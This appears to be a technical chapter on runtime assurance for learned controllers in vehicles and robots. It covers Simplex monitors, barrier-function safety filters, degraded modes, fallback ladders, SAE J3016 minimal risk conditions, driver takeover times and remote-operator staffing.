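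Besides accounting for every delay, designers must prevent harmful transients during a switch, such as a jerk of the wheel when the fallback starts from an outdated steering angle. They must also ensure that exactly one controller supplies the output at all times. The brakes could receive contradictory commands if both did, and the car would coast towards the truck if neither did.

If one monitor requests braking and another requests steering, an arbitrator has to choose between them. ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the trusted components themselves. This requirement matters most for the input manager because the monitor and the fallback both depend on its data, so an undetected fault there is a common-cause failure that could disable both.

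ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed main controller. Its standard allows a human to act as either the unassured controller or the recovery function.

### Adjusting the command instead of replacing it

A switch can only choose between the learned controller's command and the fallback's. A filter can send a command in between. Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every step, finding the command closest to the proposed one that still satisfies a safety condition. The usual condition is the barrier-function inequality

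(rate of change of h) + k × h ≥ 0

where k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general form allows any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.) The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so the car stays in the recoverable set.

For the car, h changes at the rate −v(1 + c/a), where c is the commanded acceleration and a the maximum braking. The inequality becomes

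c ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the truck, and k is 1 per second. The margin is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7 metres, so c can be at most 6 × (16.7/20 − 1), or −1 m/s². If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², the filter instead sends the nearest permitted command, which is to brake at 1 m/s².

| Distance to truck at 20 m/s | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
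|---|---|---|
| 63.3 m | 30 m | 3 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |
| 30 m | −3.3 m | −7 m/s² |

The filter starts to limit the learned controller 63 metres from the truck and requires full braking only at the edge of the recoverable set. A larger k makes it act later and more abruptly. With k at 2 per second, the filter would let the car accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when it is 50 metres from the truck.

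The filter needs a margin whose rate of change depends on the command. If the margin were only the distance d, its rate of change would be −v whatever the learned controller proposed, so the optimiser could not affect the inequality by changing the command.

In the last row, no command is permitted because the car cannot brake harder than 6 m/s². This cannot happen to the example car inside the recoverable set, where full braking always keeps h from falling. But the car might end up outside it because the truck pulled out in front or the model overestimated the car's brakes. Two safety conditions can also conflict, for example when avoiding the truck ahead requires braking at 5 m/s² but a vehicle close behind makes it unsafe to brake harder than 4 m/s².

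The optimiser then returns no answer, so designers must decide in advance what the car will do. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this case. Full braking from 30 metres would not prevent the crash, but it would reduce the impact speed from 20 to about 6 m/s. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a 2026 paper on competing robots, describes a filter that searches for a nearby safe command for a fixed number of steps, then hands over to a learned fallback if it finds none. Since that fallback and the test for safe commands are both learned, their error rates are unknown too.

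### Chattering and the return of control

Control can switch back and forth between the two controllers many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the truck is now moving at 20 m/s and the learned controller repeatedly drives too close to it. At that speed the car needs a gap of 23.9 metres. When the gap gets smaller, the fallback brakes hard. If the brakes respond at once, a tenth of a second later the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s and needs only 21.5 metres, so the monitor returns control. The learned controller accelerates until the gap is too small again, and the cycle repeats about three times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

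The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting the threshold for returning control further inside the envelope than the threshold for taking it away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another takeover for the next four steps.

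A latched takeover keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the jet is on a collision-free course, and other systems need a human to reset them. In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, the main controller stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it manually. The monitor therefore has to remember who has control:

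```
if the learned controller has control and margin(next_state) <= buffer:
    give control to the fallback
else if the fallback has control and release_condition(state):
    give control to the learned controller
else:
    leave control where it is
```

Phan and colleagues tried a release condition based on prediction, as well as one based on distance from the threshold. The monitor simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control only if it would not trigger another takeover. As with gatekeeper, this simulation is hard to do for a controller that reacts to camera images, whereas the distance rule doesn't need it.

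Phan and colleagues say the release condition does not affect safety, because the takeover check resumes as soon as control returns. That is right if the check is reliable, but a poor release condition can make the system rely on the check far more often. For example, a car that has slowed to walking pace 20 metres behind a stationary truck has plenty of margin, so a rule based on margin alone would return control to a network that still cannot detect the truck.

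Sources disagree on whether filtering stops chattering. Hobbs and colleagues recommend it for that purpose because a filter's output varies smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) counts chattering as a drawback of filters and prefers Simplex for real-time systems with little computing power. The disagreement may come from how late the filter acts. With k at 1 per second, the example filter slows the car gradually. With a very large k, it would do nothing until the car was almost at the edge and then apply full braking, much as a switch does.

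### Retraining during a takeover

Returning control is more useful if the learned controller has stopped making the mistake that triggered the switch. In Neural Simplex, the learned controller keeps proposing commands while the fallback is in control, but they go to a one-step simulation instead of the vehicle. Commands that would take the vehicle out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty, and a training program updates the controller's network before the monitor returns control.

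Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. It proposed an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before retraining and 8 afterwards, and the number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met.

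They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump and cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the monitor must reject an overdose before delivery. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The original network reached an unrecoverable state every time when tested alone on 1,000 starting states, while the retrained one never did.

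These results show that a network can learn from its takeovers, but the test conditions were favourable. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughant training and testing, and the pancreas network had a lot of room to improve. The retrained rover still needed its fallback in about one run in 125. Retraining in service is also a software update, so the earlier test results came from an older version.

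### Checking an untrusted fallback during operation

The original Simplex architecture depends on a fallback that engineers have proved safe in advance. They can prove this with a formula for a car that only has to brake, but the proof is much harder for a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for this proof by having the monitor check each fallback plan before relying on it.

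At every step, the fallback takes the learned controller's next command and adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. For the car, the full sequence could be "accelerate for a tenth of a second, then brake until stopped". The monitor simulates the full sequence. If it is safe throughout and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, the monitor stores it and the car carries out the first command. If the sequence fails this check, or the check takes too long, the car continues with the last sequence that passed.

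The system starts with a safe sequence, and the monitor only replaces it with another safe one, so a safe sequence is always available. This proof requires the monitor and its model of the system to be correct, but not either controller. The stored sequence cannot respond to events after the monitor has checked it. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also computed ranges of possible positions that allow for sensor errors and disturbances. Computing these ranges for seven simulated robots took about two milliseconds or less.

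In a harder test, twelve robots had to cross a circle without coming within 1.7 units of one another. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second test used simulated F-16 jets and neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three jets, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other, inside the usual 500-foot limit for a near collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept the three jets at least 1,602 feet apart. Both methods were safe with four jets. The networks alone kept them 5,342 feet apart and Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,600 feet apart, so Black-Box Simplex changed their routes much less. It also kept fifteen jets at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

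Half a foot of spare distance is enough only if the simulation is exact. Computing time also limits how far ahead the check can simulate. A laptop simulated one jet about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated fifteen jets one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of each jet's flight in the two seconds between decisions. A longer check would need parallel computing. Without it, the jets would keep following their stored sequences.

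Maderbacher and colleagues keep a verified fallback but enlarge the set of states from which it is known to recover during operation. When the main controller's command would lead out of this set, the system checks whether the fallback could recover from the new state. If so, it adds that state and its surroundings to the set. If not, it can search for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the set, and add this sequence to the fallback as a repair.

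On simplified models of two Formula One tracks, the main controller needed many new proofs in the first lap and about 40 per lap after that. Each proof took less than a second, compared with 10 milliseconds for an ordinary check. Trying to add larger regions at a time cut the number of successful extensions from 2,945 to 803 over 7.5 laps, but the fallback acted 268 times instead of 123 because larger regions are harder to prove safe. The method does not prevent chattering, or rapid switching between the main controller and the fallback. This happened in a separate test with two connected water tanks, when the tanks were almost full and the main controller always kept the inflow high.

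Researchers still start from Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses it to limit a learned controller to conditions in which its safety assumptions hold. In Neural Simplex, the learned and trusted parts cooperated only on control commands, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation to perception. This could address errors such as a missed truck closer to their source, but more communication between the parts also gives errors more ways to spread.

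### Training with the filter active

Developers can also use a filter during the original training, so that a robot learning by trial and error can explore without damaging itself or hurting anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a controller trained this way may come to rely on the filter, though it may never learn to be safe if trained without one.

Phan and colleagues found extreme reliance on the filter in a small experiment. They trained networks to balance a pendulum, and whenever a network proposed an unrecoverable command, they replaced the command and trained the network only on the replacement. They then tested the networks without a filter from 1,000 starting states. Every run ended with an unrecoverable command, on average after about 15 of 500 steps. Networks that were instead penalized for their own unrecoverable proposals completed all 1,000 runs without an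 unrecoverable command.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller trained through a safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller, without knowing that the filter exists. The proof requires the same filter to stay active after training and to be perfect, meaning that it blocks every command that would leave the largest possible safe set and no others. In simulated benchmark tasks, the filtered controllers had no safety violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered controllers.

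The two results are compatible because Phan and colleagues removed the filter for testing and Oh and colleagues kept it. The theorem covers the commands that reach the vehicle, not the ones the network proposes. If the filter changes "accelerate" to "brake" just before the truck, proposing either command leads to the same outcome and reward. The reward then doesn't train the network to brake, and its performance with the filter is no evidence of how it would drive without one.

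The broadest evidence on reliance comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers with different kinds of runtime assurance or none, and tested them with it on and off. They concluded that training with runtime assurance always risks making controllers dependent on it. When they repeated earlier studies under equal conditions, almost all the claimed advantages of safe training methods disappeared. Some of those studies had given the safe methods easier starting points or more careful tuning.

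More recent experiments support training with the filter if it will also be present in use. In *FAITH* (2026), controllers not trained through the filter performed their tasks worse because they had not adapted to it, and were slightly less safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports that robots trained and deployed with the same filter learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing runtime assurance worsened a simulated drone's control, but the researchers also removed the penalty for overrides, so the result does not distinguish better learning from dependence on the filter.

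A controller's reliance on the filter matters even if the filter is never switched off. If the filter misses one unsafe command in a thousand, a controller that proposes one every 1,000 hours gets one through about once in a million hours, while a controller that proposes one every hour gets one through about every 1,000 hours. Developers can check for this reliance by switching the filter off in simulation and counting the unsafe proposals, and can reduce it by penalising overrides during training.

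## What should a system do in a degraded mode?

The fallback controller can return control within seconds if the truck ahead drives off, but mud on the car's camera remains a problem until somebody cleans the lens. Stopping in the lane is a crude response to a lasting problem, so designers plan a degraded mode in which the car drives more slowly and does less until it reaches a better place to stop.

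### Specifying the mode

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, recommends that for every condition a monitor checks, designers state the assumption behind it, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. It also recommends explicit limits on what the system may still do in a degraded mode, because such a mode is more than normal operation with worse performance.

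For the example car, suppose that a simple lane-following program, written without machine learning, can steer using the lidar and a stored map. A specification for an unreliable camera could then look like this:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The camera's object list includes every obstacle that the lidar detects within 50 metres |
| Signal | A comparison of the two, ten times a second, and a check for a frozen or blocked image |
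| Trigger | The list omits the same lidar object for half a second, or the image check fails for one second |
| Response | The lane-following program takes control within half a second and slows the car at 2 m/s² |
| Functions kept | Staying in lane, braking for obstacles, moving onto a clear shoulder |
| Functions lost | Overtaking, crossing junctions with traffic lights, picking up passengers |
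| Limits | At most 8 m/s, acceleration of at most 1 m/s², lidar range of at least 30 metres |
| Longest duration | Six minutes |
| Intended end | The car parks off the road and calls a technician |
| If it cannot get there | The car stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help |
| Return to normal | A technician cleans and tests the camera, then releases the car |

The emergency brake stays active throughout, including the six seconds the car needs to slow from 20 to 8 m/s. At 8 m/s on a wet road, the car can stop within about 15 metres, half the minimum lidar range, even with a half-second delay and a two-metre position error.

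The car loses some functions because lidar can't support them. Lidar cannot distinguish a red light from a green one, so the car must leave the road or stop before the next set of lights. The time limit also restricts where the car may operate at all. In six minutes at 8 m/s it covers 2.9 kilometres, so a road with no shoulder or lay-by for five kilometres doesn't suit this mode. The developer can find such roads on the map beforehand.

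The last row is strict because a wet lens may clear and blur again every few minutes. According to the survey, a system should resume normal operation only after the original condition is resolved and the system's authority to act is renewed. The survey also recommends limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts.

### Time at risk

The six-minute limit comes from a simple product:

added risk = failure rate in the degraded mode × time spent in it

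At 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, six minutes (a tenth of an hour) adds a risk of 10⁻⁶.

The car's fault tree shows where such a rate might come from. Without the camera, the detector's miss probability is effectively 1, so only the emergency system protects the car from an obstacle, and the crash rate rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. At 8 m/s instead of 20, the car meets obstacles 40% as often, which lowers the rate to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. The lidar also gets more measurements of each obstacle before the car reaches it. If that cuts the emergency system's misses by slightly more than half, the rate falls to about 10⁻⁵.

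This is 100 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour in the fault-tree example, so one six-minute episode carries as much risk as ten hours of driving at the limit. If the camera fails once in 1,000 hours, these episodes add an average of 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour. If false alarms trigger the mode every hour, they add 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, which is ten times the limit. A trigger that is too sensitive can therefore make the car less safe.

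The calculation also needs a failure rate for the conditions that caused the degradation. In the fault-tree example, fog made the lidar miss half of all obstacles. If fog rather than mud has blinded the camera, six minutes in degraded mode adds a risk of about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The specification's minimum lidar range is meant to catch this case.

Airlines apply the same idea through minimum equipment lists. An aircraft often has something broken when it is due to leave, and the list states which items may be out of order, under what extra conditions and for how long. For example, an airline might have to keep an aircraft with a faulty de-icing system out of icing conditions. In the United States, each airline writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list for the aircraft type but not looser. Many items have a fixed repair deadline of three, ten or 120 days.

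Suppose one of two identical units has failed and the other fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the aircraft flies ten hours a day, the chance of losing the second unit is 3 × 10⁻⁴ within three days and 10⁻³ within ten days. Either risk may be acceptable if the crew can land safely with neither unit working, but not if losing both would be catastrophic.

### Responses between normal operation and a full stop

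Designers usually want a degraded system to keep as much function as its remaining equipment can support. The mildest response leaves the learned controller in charge under tighter limits. For example, when rain cuts a car's lidar range to 40 metres, the car needs a lower top speed but can keep the same controller. A robot might keep working in a smaller area or stop using a skill that depends on a failed sensor.

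If the learned controller itself is the problem, a simpler controller can carry on with part of the job. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) measures something close to what is lost in this step. In its design, a learned model predicts the results of 16 possible movements and ranks them. A shield of eight fixed checks, on things like collisions and stopping distance, can reject any of the movements. The ranking may run on a nearby server, and if a decision takes more than 300 milliseconds, the robot acts without the ranking.

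In 600 simulated episodes, the full system completed 62 per cent of its tasks and had collisions in 3 per cent of episodes. With the shield but no ranking, it completed 55 per cent and had collisions in 4 per cent. Losing the learned model therefore lowered task completion but reduced safety little, if at all, since the one-point difference in collisions is within sampling error. The mode would be common, because the server missed its deadline in 0.4 per cent of decisions, or about once every 40 seconds at its median speed.

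When the system can no longer do useful work, it can stop or enter a holding state, as an aircraft does when it circles. It can also hand over to a person, who may be able to finish the job but may take a long time to respond.

### The fallback ladder

The shield sometimes rejects every movement on offer. Zhong and colleagues specify four steps for this case, which they call a fallback ladder:

1. **Safe stop.** The robot carries out a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
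2. **Recover.** It reverses to the last state in which the shield allowed some movement.
3. **Replan.** It generates a larger and more varied set of movements over a shorter period and tries again.
4. **Escalate.** It requests remote control by a person and saves its recent observations for later analysis.

The robot is supposed to try these steps in order until one succeeds. If it did exactly that, it would never get past the first step, because the design assumes that a safe stop is always available. Presumably the robot stops first and then uses the other steps to get moving again.

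Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot reaches each step alongside its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful. Their results support this. Adding the shield to the basic controller cut the share of episodes with a collision from 18 to 4 per cent, but raised the share in which the robot got stuck from 12 to 17 per cent.

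However, they report only a total for the ladder, which the full system used in 8 per cent of episodes. People intervened in 12 per cent, so at least some interventions must have happened without it. An operator planning to run a thousand of these robots could not tell from these figures how many requests for help to expect. The results also come only from simulation, where a safe stop is easier to guarantee than on a real machine.

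### When stopping is dangerous

The time-at-risk calculation also applies to a stationary car. Suppose traffic hits a car stopped in a live lane at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and a recovery truck takes half an hour to arrive. The wait adds a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 50 times the risk of driving slowly for six minutes to reach the shoulder. These rates are invented. A designer who counts only the risk while the car is moving will always favour stopping at once.

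An aeroplane's fallback may be to fly in a circle, which it can do only until its fuel runs low. A spacecraft may be able to hold its fallback for longer. Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which one spacecraft can circle another indefinitely without using its engines. They warn that the slightest push can move a system out of a holding state like this, so the fallback should also steer it back.

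If someone cuts a walking robot's power, it falls over, perhaps onto the person it was helping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that cutting power is also dangerous when a robot is carrying a person or holding something hot or fragile. Such a robot may need to put down its load, retreat or brace itself against a support. Its balance controller must keep working when the network fails, and the robot needs enough battery power in reserve to finish the manoeuvre. An emergency-stop button that cuts all power would prevent the robot from doing this.

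Switching off an insulin pump, as the fallback in the Neural Simplex experiments did, protects against an overdose. But a person with type 1 diabetes needs some insulin all day, so leaving the pump off for hours is also dangerous. Commercial pumps that adjust the dose automatically therefore usually return to a preset rate when they lose the glucose signal. The preset rate doesn't require a sensor, but it cannot respond to a meal or to a large dose the pump has just given, so the patient has to check glucose levels by other means.

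### Fallback and minimal risk condition in SAE J3016

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, gives road vehicles a standard vocabulary for fallback. It calls the real-time work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, the "dynamic driving task". The fallback is the response when a failure affects this task or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. A person performing the fallback can either keep driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, but an automated system must bring it to that condition.

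| Level | Who normally drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A person, with help from the system | The same person |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | A person who must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, without such limits | The system |

A Level 3 system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. It may be able to pull onto a clear shoulder by itself, but that doesn't make it Level 4, because a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed. On the way there, the Level 4 system may limit its speed, which the standard calls "limp-home mode", and may briefly leave its operational design domain. The example car's degraded mode is a Level 4 fallback of this kind.

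J3016 distinguishes the fallback from a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a function of the vehicle and not of the automated driving system. This strategy stops the vehicle in its path if a Level 3 user never responds, or if a failure is so severe that the driving system can't control the vehicle at all.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates an earlier J3016 definition of the minimal risk condition. Under that definition, a user or system may bring a vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. The definition leaves open whether a stop in a live lane qualifies.

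A critique from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that how to judge a vehicle that stops in its lane should depend on why it stopped. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is the best outcome. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car can still move, but the system cannot detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may again be the best this system can do, but a working system would have reached the shoulder.

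The critique therefore proposes the terms "attainable condition", for the best state the system can reach in its present condition, and "expected condition", for the best state a working system could reach in the same vehicle and surroundings. Without the second term, a car that can only stop in its lane would always achieve its "minimal risk condition" and so count as Level 4, leaving nothing to distinguish Level 4 from Level 3. The critique concedes that the line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, since a brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

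The proposal is useful for the example car despite this difficulty. When mud covers the camera, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. The developer should count a stop in the lane as a failure of the degraded mode, even when no better stop was possible. Otherwise the developer could report a perfect record of reaching a minimal risk condition while the cars regularly blocked traffic.

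### Drivers as the fallback

Level 3 relies on a driver to take over, and that driver may have been reading a minute earlier. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 54 metres in that time, more than the 50.9 metres at which its monitor triggers. An average driver would therefore respond too late to replace the emergency brake.

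The average also doesn't show how long slow drivers take. Many of these experiments staged an emergency, which makes people react quickly. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over with no emergency or time pressure, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels more than half a kilometre in 26 seconds. Some of the slow drivers might have hurried in an emergency, so the upper figure probably overstates the delay there. But a system that allows only "several seconds" has to handle drivers who don't respond in time.

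Takeover time is usually measured up to the moment the driver first steers, brakes or takes hold of the wheel, which can happen before they understand the situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person at handover what the system was doing, what hazard it detected, which actions are available and how much time is left. It assigns fast physical hazards to automatic protection, and slower decisions, such as how to recover, to people. A driver is a reasonable fallback when a camera is muddy and the car can keep going safely for half a minute, but a poor one when the camera has missed a truck.

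### Queues for remote help

A driverless car can request help from someone in a remote centre. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at a time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The agents answer questions from the cars but do not drive, and the driving system can reject their advice. Other companies give remote staff more control. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. The office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and none would say.

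That number determines how many people a centre needs. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, uses the Erlang C formula, with which call centres estimate the chance that a caller has to wait. Its inputs are the number of operators, N, and the load, A, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. Suppose ten operators spend five minutes on each request:

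| Requests per hour | Load A | Chance of having to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 4% |
| 108 | 9 | 67% |
| 120 or more | 10 or more | The queue keeps growing |

Doubling the demand turns a centre where almost nobody waits into one that never catches up.

Goodall estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. That interval comes from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California, which is out of date, and disengagements are not the same as requests for help. The interval matters much less when many cars need help at once. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed help together, the whole national workforce could not serve them, even if every operator were on shift.

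Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, so it fails for the same reason as multiplying probabilities at the fault tree's AND gate. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models requests that arrive in groups. Each group comes from a single car consulting several people about what might happen next, whereas a power cut or network failure affects many cars at once.

In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 of the cars stalled. If 70 agents handled 1,500 cars at five minutes each, the last car would wait about an hour and three-quarters. At one minute each, it would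 still wait about 20 minutes.

Having each operator handle several cars might help a little. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, found that operators were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. However, its participants were alert and rested. The study also suggests that the limit depends more on how long a car can be left waiting. A hurried operator can also make things worse. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

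Waymo responded to the blackout partly by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars then send fewer requests to operators, which helps in a citywide emergency, when no realistic number of extra staff would be enough. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often go to a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach an operator in time. This is sensible for one car with a bad connection, but a network failure could make a whole fleet stop at once. In Wuhan in March 2026, over a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze together, some on elevated roads (Gioino, 2026). A police briefing attributed this to a suspected system failure (Caixin Global, 2026). A fleet's specification therefore has to state where all the cars will go if they enter the degraded mode together, and the cars must be able to get there without an answer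 from anyone.

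## What can a monitor of physical state guarantee?

The example car keeps its emergency brake active in every mode, including the degraded one, because engineers can prove that, if certain assumptions hold, the brake will stop the car short of the truck however badly the network drives. They cannot prove that the network itself would stop the car in time. The proof for the brake needs only the car's physical state, which here means its speed and its distance from the truck.

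### The invariance theorem

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The central result of runtime assurance is that a monitor and a fallback controller can make the recoverable set forward invariant. If the system starts in the recoverable set, and the fallback takes over in time whenever the next command would carry the system out of it, the system stays within its safety limits for as long as it operates. Hobbs and colleagues stress that this holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller", which here is the learned controller.

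For the car, the margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance to the truck minus the distance the car needs to stop. The proof assumes that the measurements are exact, the brakes respond at once and the truck stands still.

1. At the start, h is at least zero.
2. At each check, the monitor predicts h at the next check. If the prediction is at least zero, the learned controller's command goes through. The margin cannot dip below zero and recover between checks, because it changes at the rate −v(1 + c/a), where c is the commanded acceleration. The car cannot brake harder than a, so this rate is never positive.
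3. If the prediction is negative, the fallback brakes fully. Then c equals −a, the rate is zero, and h keeps its present value.
4. Either way, h is still at least zero at the next check, and the same argument applies again from there.

Since h ≥ 0 means d is at least v²/(2a), the distance never becomes negative. At worst, the car stops just touching the truck. Mehmood and colleagues prove the safety of Black-Box Simplex by the same kind of induction, using a stored safe sequence of commands instead of the margin.

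Step 3 is an instance of Nagumo's condition, named after the mathematician Mitio Nagumo. A system stays in a set if, at every point on the set's edge, its motion points inward or along the edge. If the state x changes at the rate f(x, u(x)) under a controller u, and the set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, u(x)) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. If the motion and the edge are smooth enough, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

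The condition fails for any moving car at the edge of the allowed set, where d = 0, because d decreases at the rate v. It holds at the edge of the recoverable set, but with no margin, so even a small error in the assumptions can make it fail.

The proof uses no property of the learned controller's commands, so the theorem holds at any error rate, whether the network proposes a dangerous command once a year or ten times a second. Engineers can therefore prove it without test miles or an operational profile for the network.

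The error rate does affect how useful the car is. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could trivially guarantee safety by rejecting every command. They prove a separate "transparency" theorem, which gives three conditions under which the learned controller keeps control at every step. All its commands must be recoverable, the fallback must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. A network that often proposes dangerous commands violates the first condition, and the car spends much of its time braking.

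### What breaks when an assumption is false

Suppose the network drives at 20 m/s up to the edge of the recoverable set, 33.3 metres from the truck, and the fallback brakes there with no extra margin.

| Assumption | What is true instead | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The model of motion is right: the road is level | A 5 per cent downhill slope cuts braking to 5.5 m/s² | 5.7 m/s |
| Nothing disturbs the situation: the truck stands still | It rolls back towards the car at 1 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
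| The sensors are accurate | The lidar reading is one metre too long | 3.5 m/s |
| The takeover is immediate | The brakes respond a tenth of a second late | 4.9 m/s |
| The brakes have enough authority | Worn brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 8.2 m/s |
| The written limit covers the hazard | The car stops in time, but a van runs into it from behind | Depends on the van |

The theorem holds only as far as the car moves according to the model's equations of motion, so a second monitor can check for deviations. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier design of theirs with a controller monitor, which checks whether a command is safe according to the model, and a model monitor, which checks whether the vehicle has been moving as the model predicts. The model monitor can only compare the prediction with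 motion that has already happened, so it could detect weak braking on a wet road only after the brakes came on, which may be too late.

The proof requires a limit on the worst disturbance, not just the average one. If the truck can roll back faster than the engineers assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the monitor receives no signal of this.

**Sensors.** A bad measurement can delay the fallback or make it dangerous. If a fighter jet's navigation unit fails, the ground-avoidance system Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Its requirements therefore forbid a recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed, which leaves the pilot without this protection until the subsystem works again.

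The monitor's reaction time includes the time it takes to process its measurements, so a slow, accurate estimate of the car's position may be worse than a fast, rough one.

A safety proof can rely on a force that the actuator cannot deliver. In the damped-spring example from Hobbs and colleagues, the fallback's formula gives a force of up to 1.27 units inside the ellipse of safe states, but the actuator in their model supplies at most one. The ellipse happens to remain safe with the weaker force, though showing this takes an extra calculation. With a weak enough actuator, the weight would leave the ellipse.

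The theorem covers only the limits that someone wrote down. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, because a sudden pull-up beside a tanker could cause a collision. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

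The theorem also assumes that the car starts in the recoverable set. A truck pulling out close in front can make this assumption false even if the network and the monitor both work correctly.

### Robust guarantees and lost operating room

Engineers can replace an exact assumption with a range and require the safety condition to hold for every value in that range. At the edge, the rate of change of h must be at least zero for every possible disturbance w. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is an infinite number of conditions. But checking the corners of the range is enough if the motion depends linearly on the disturbance and the range has flat sides.

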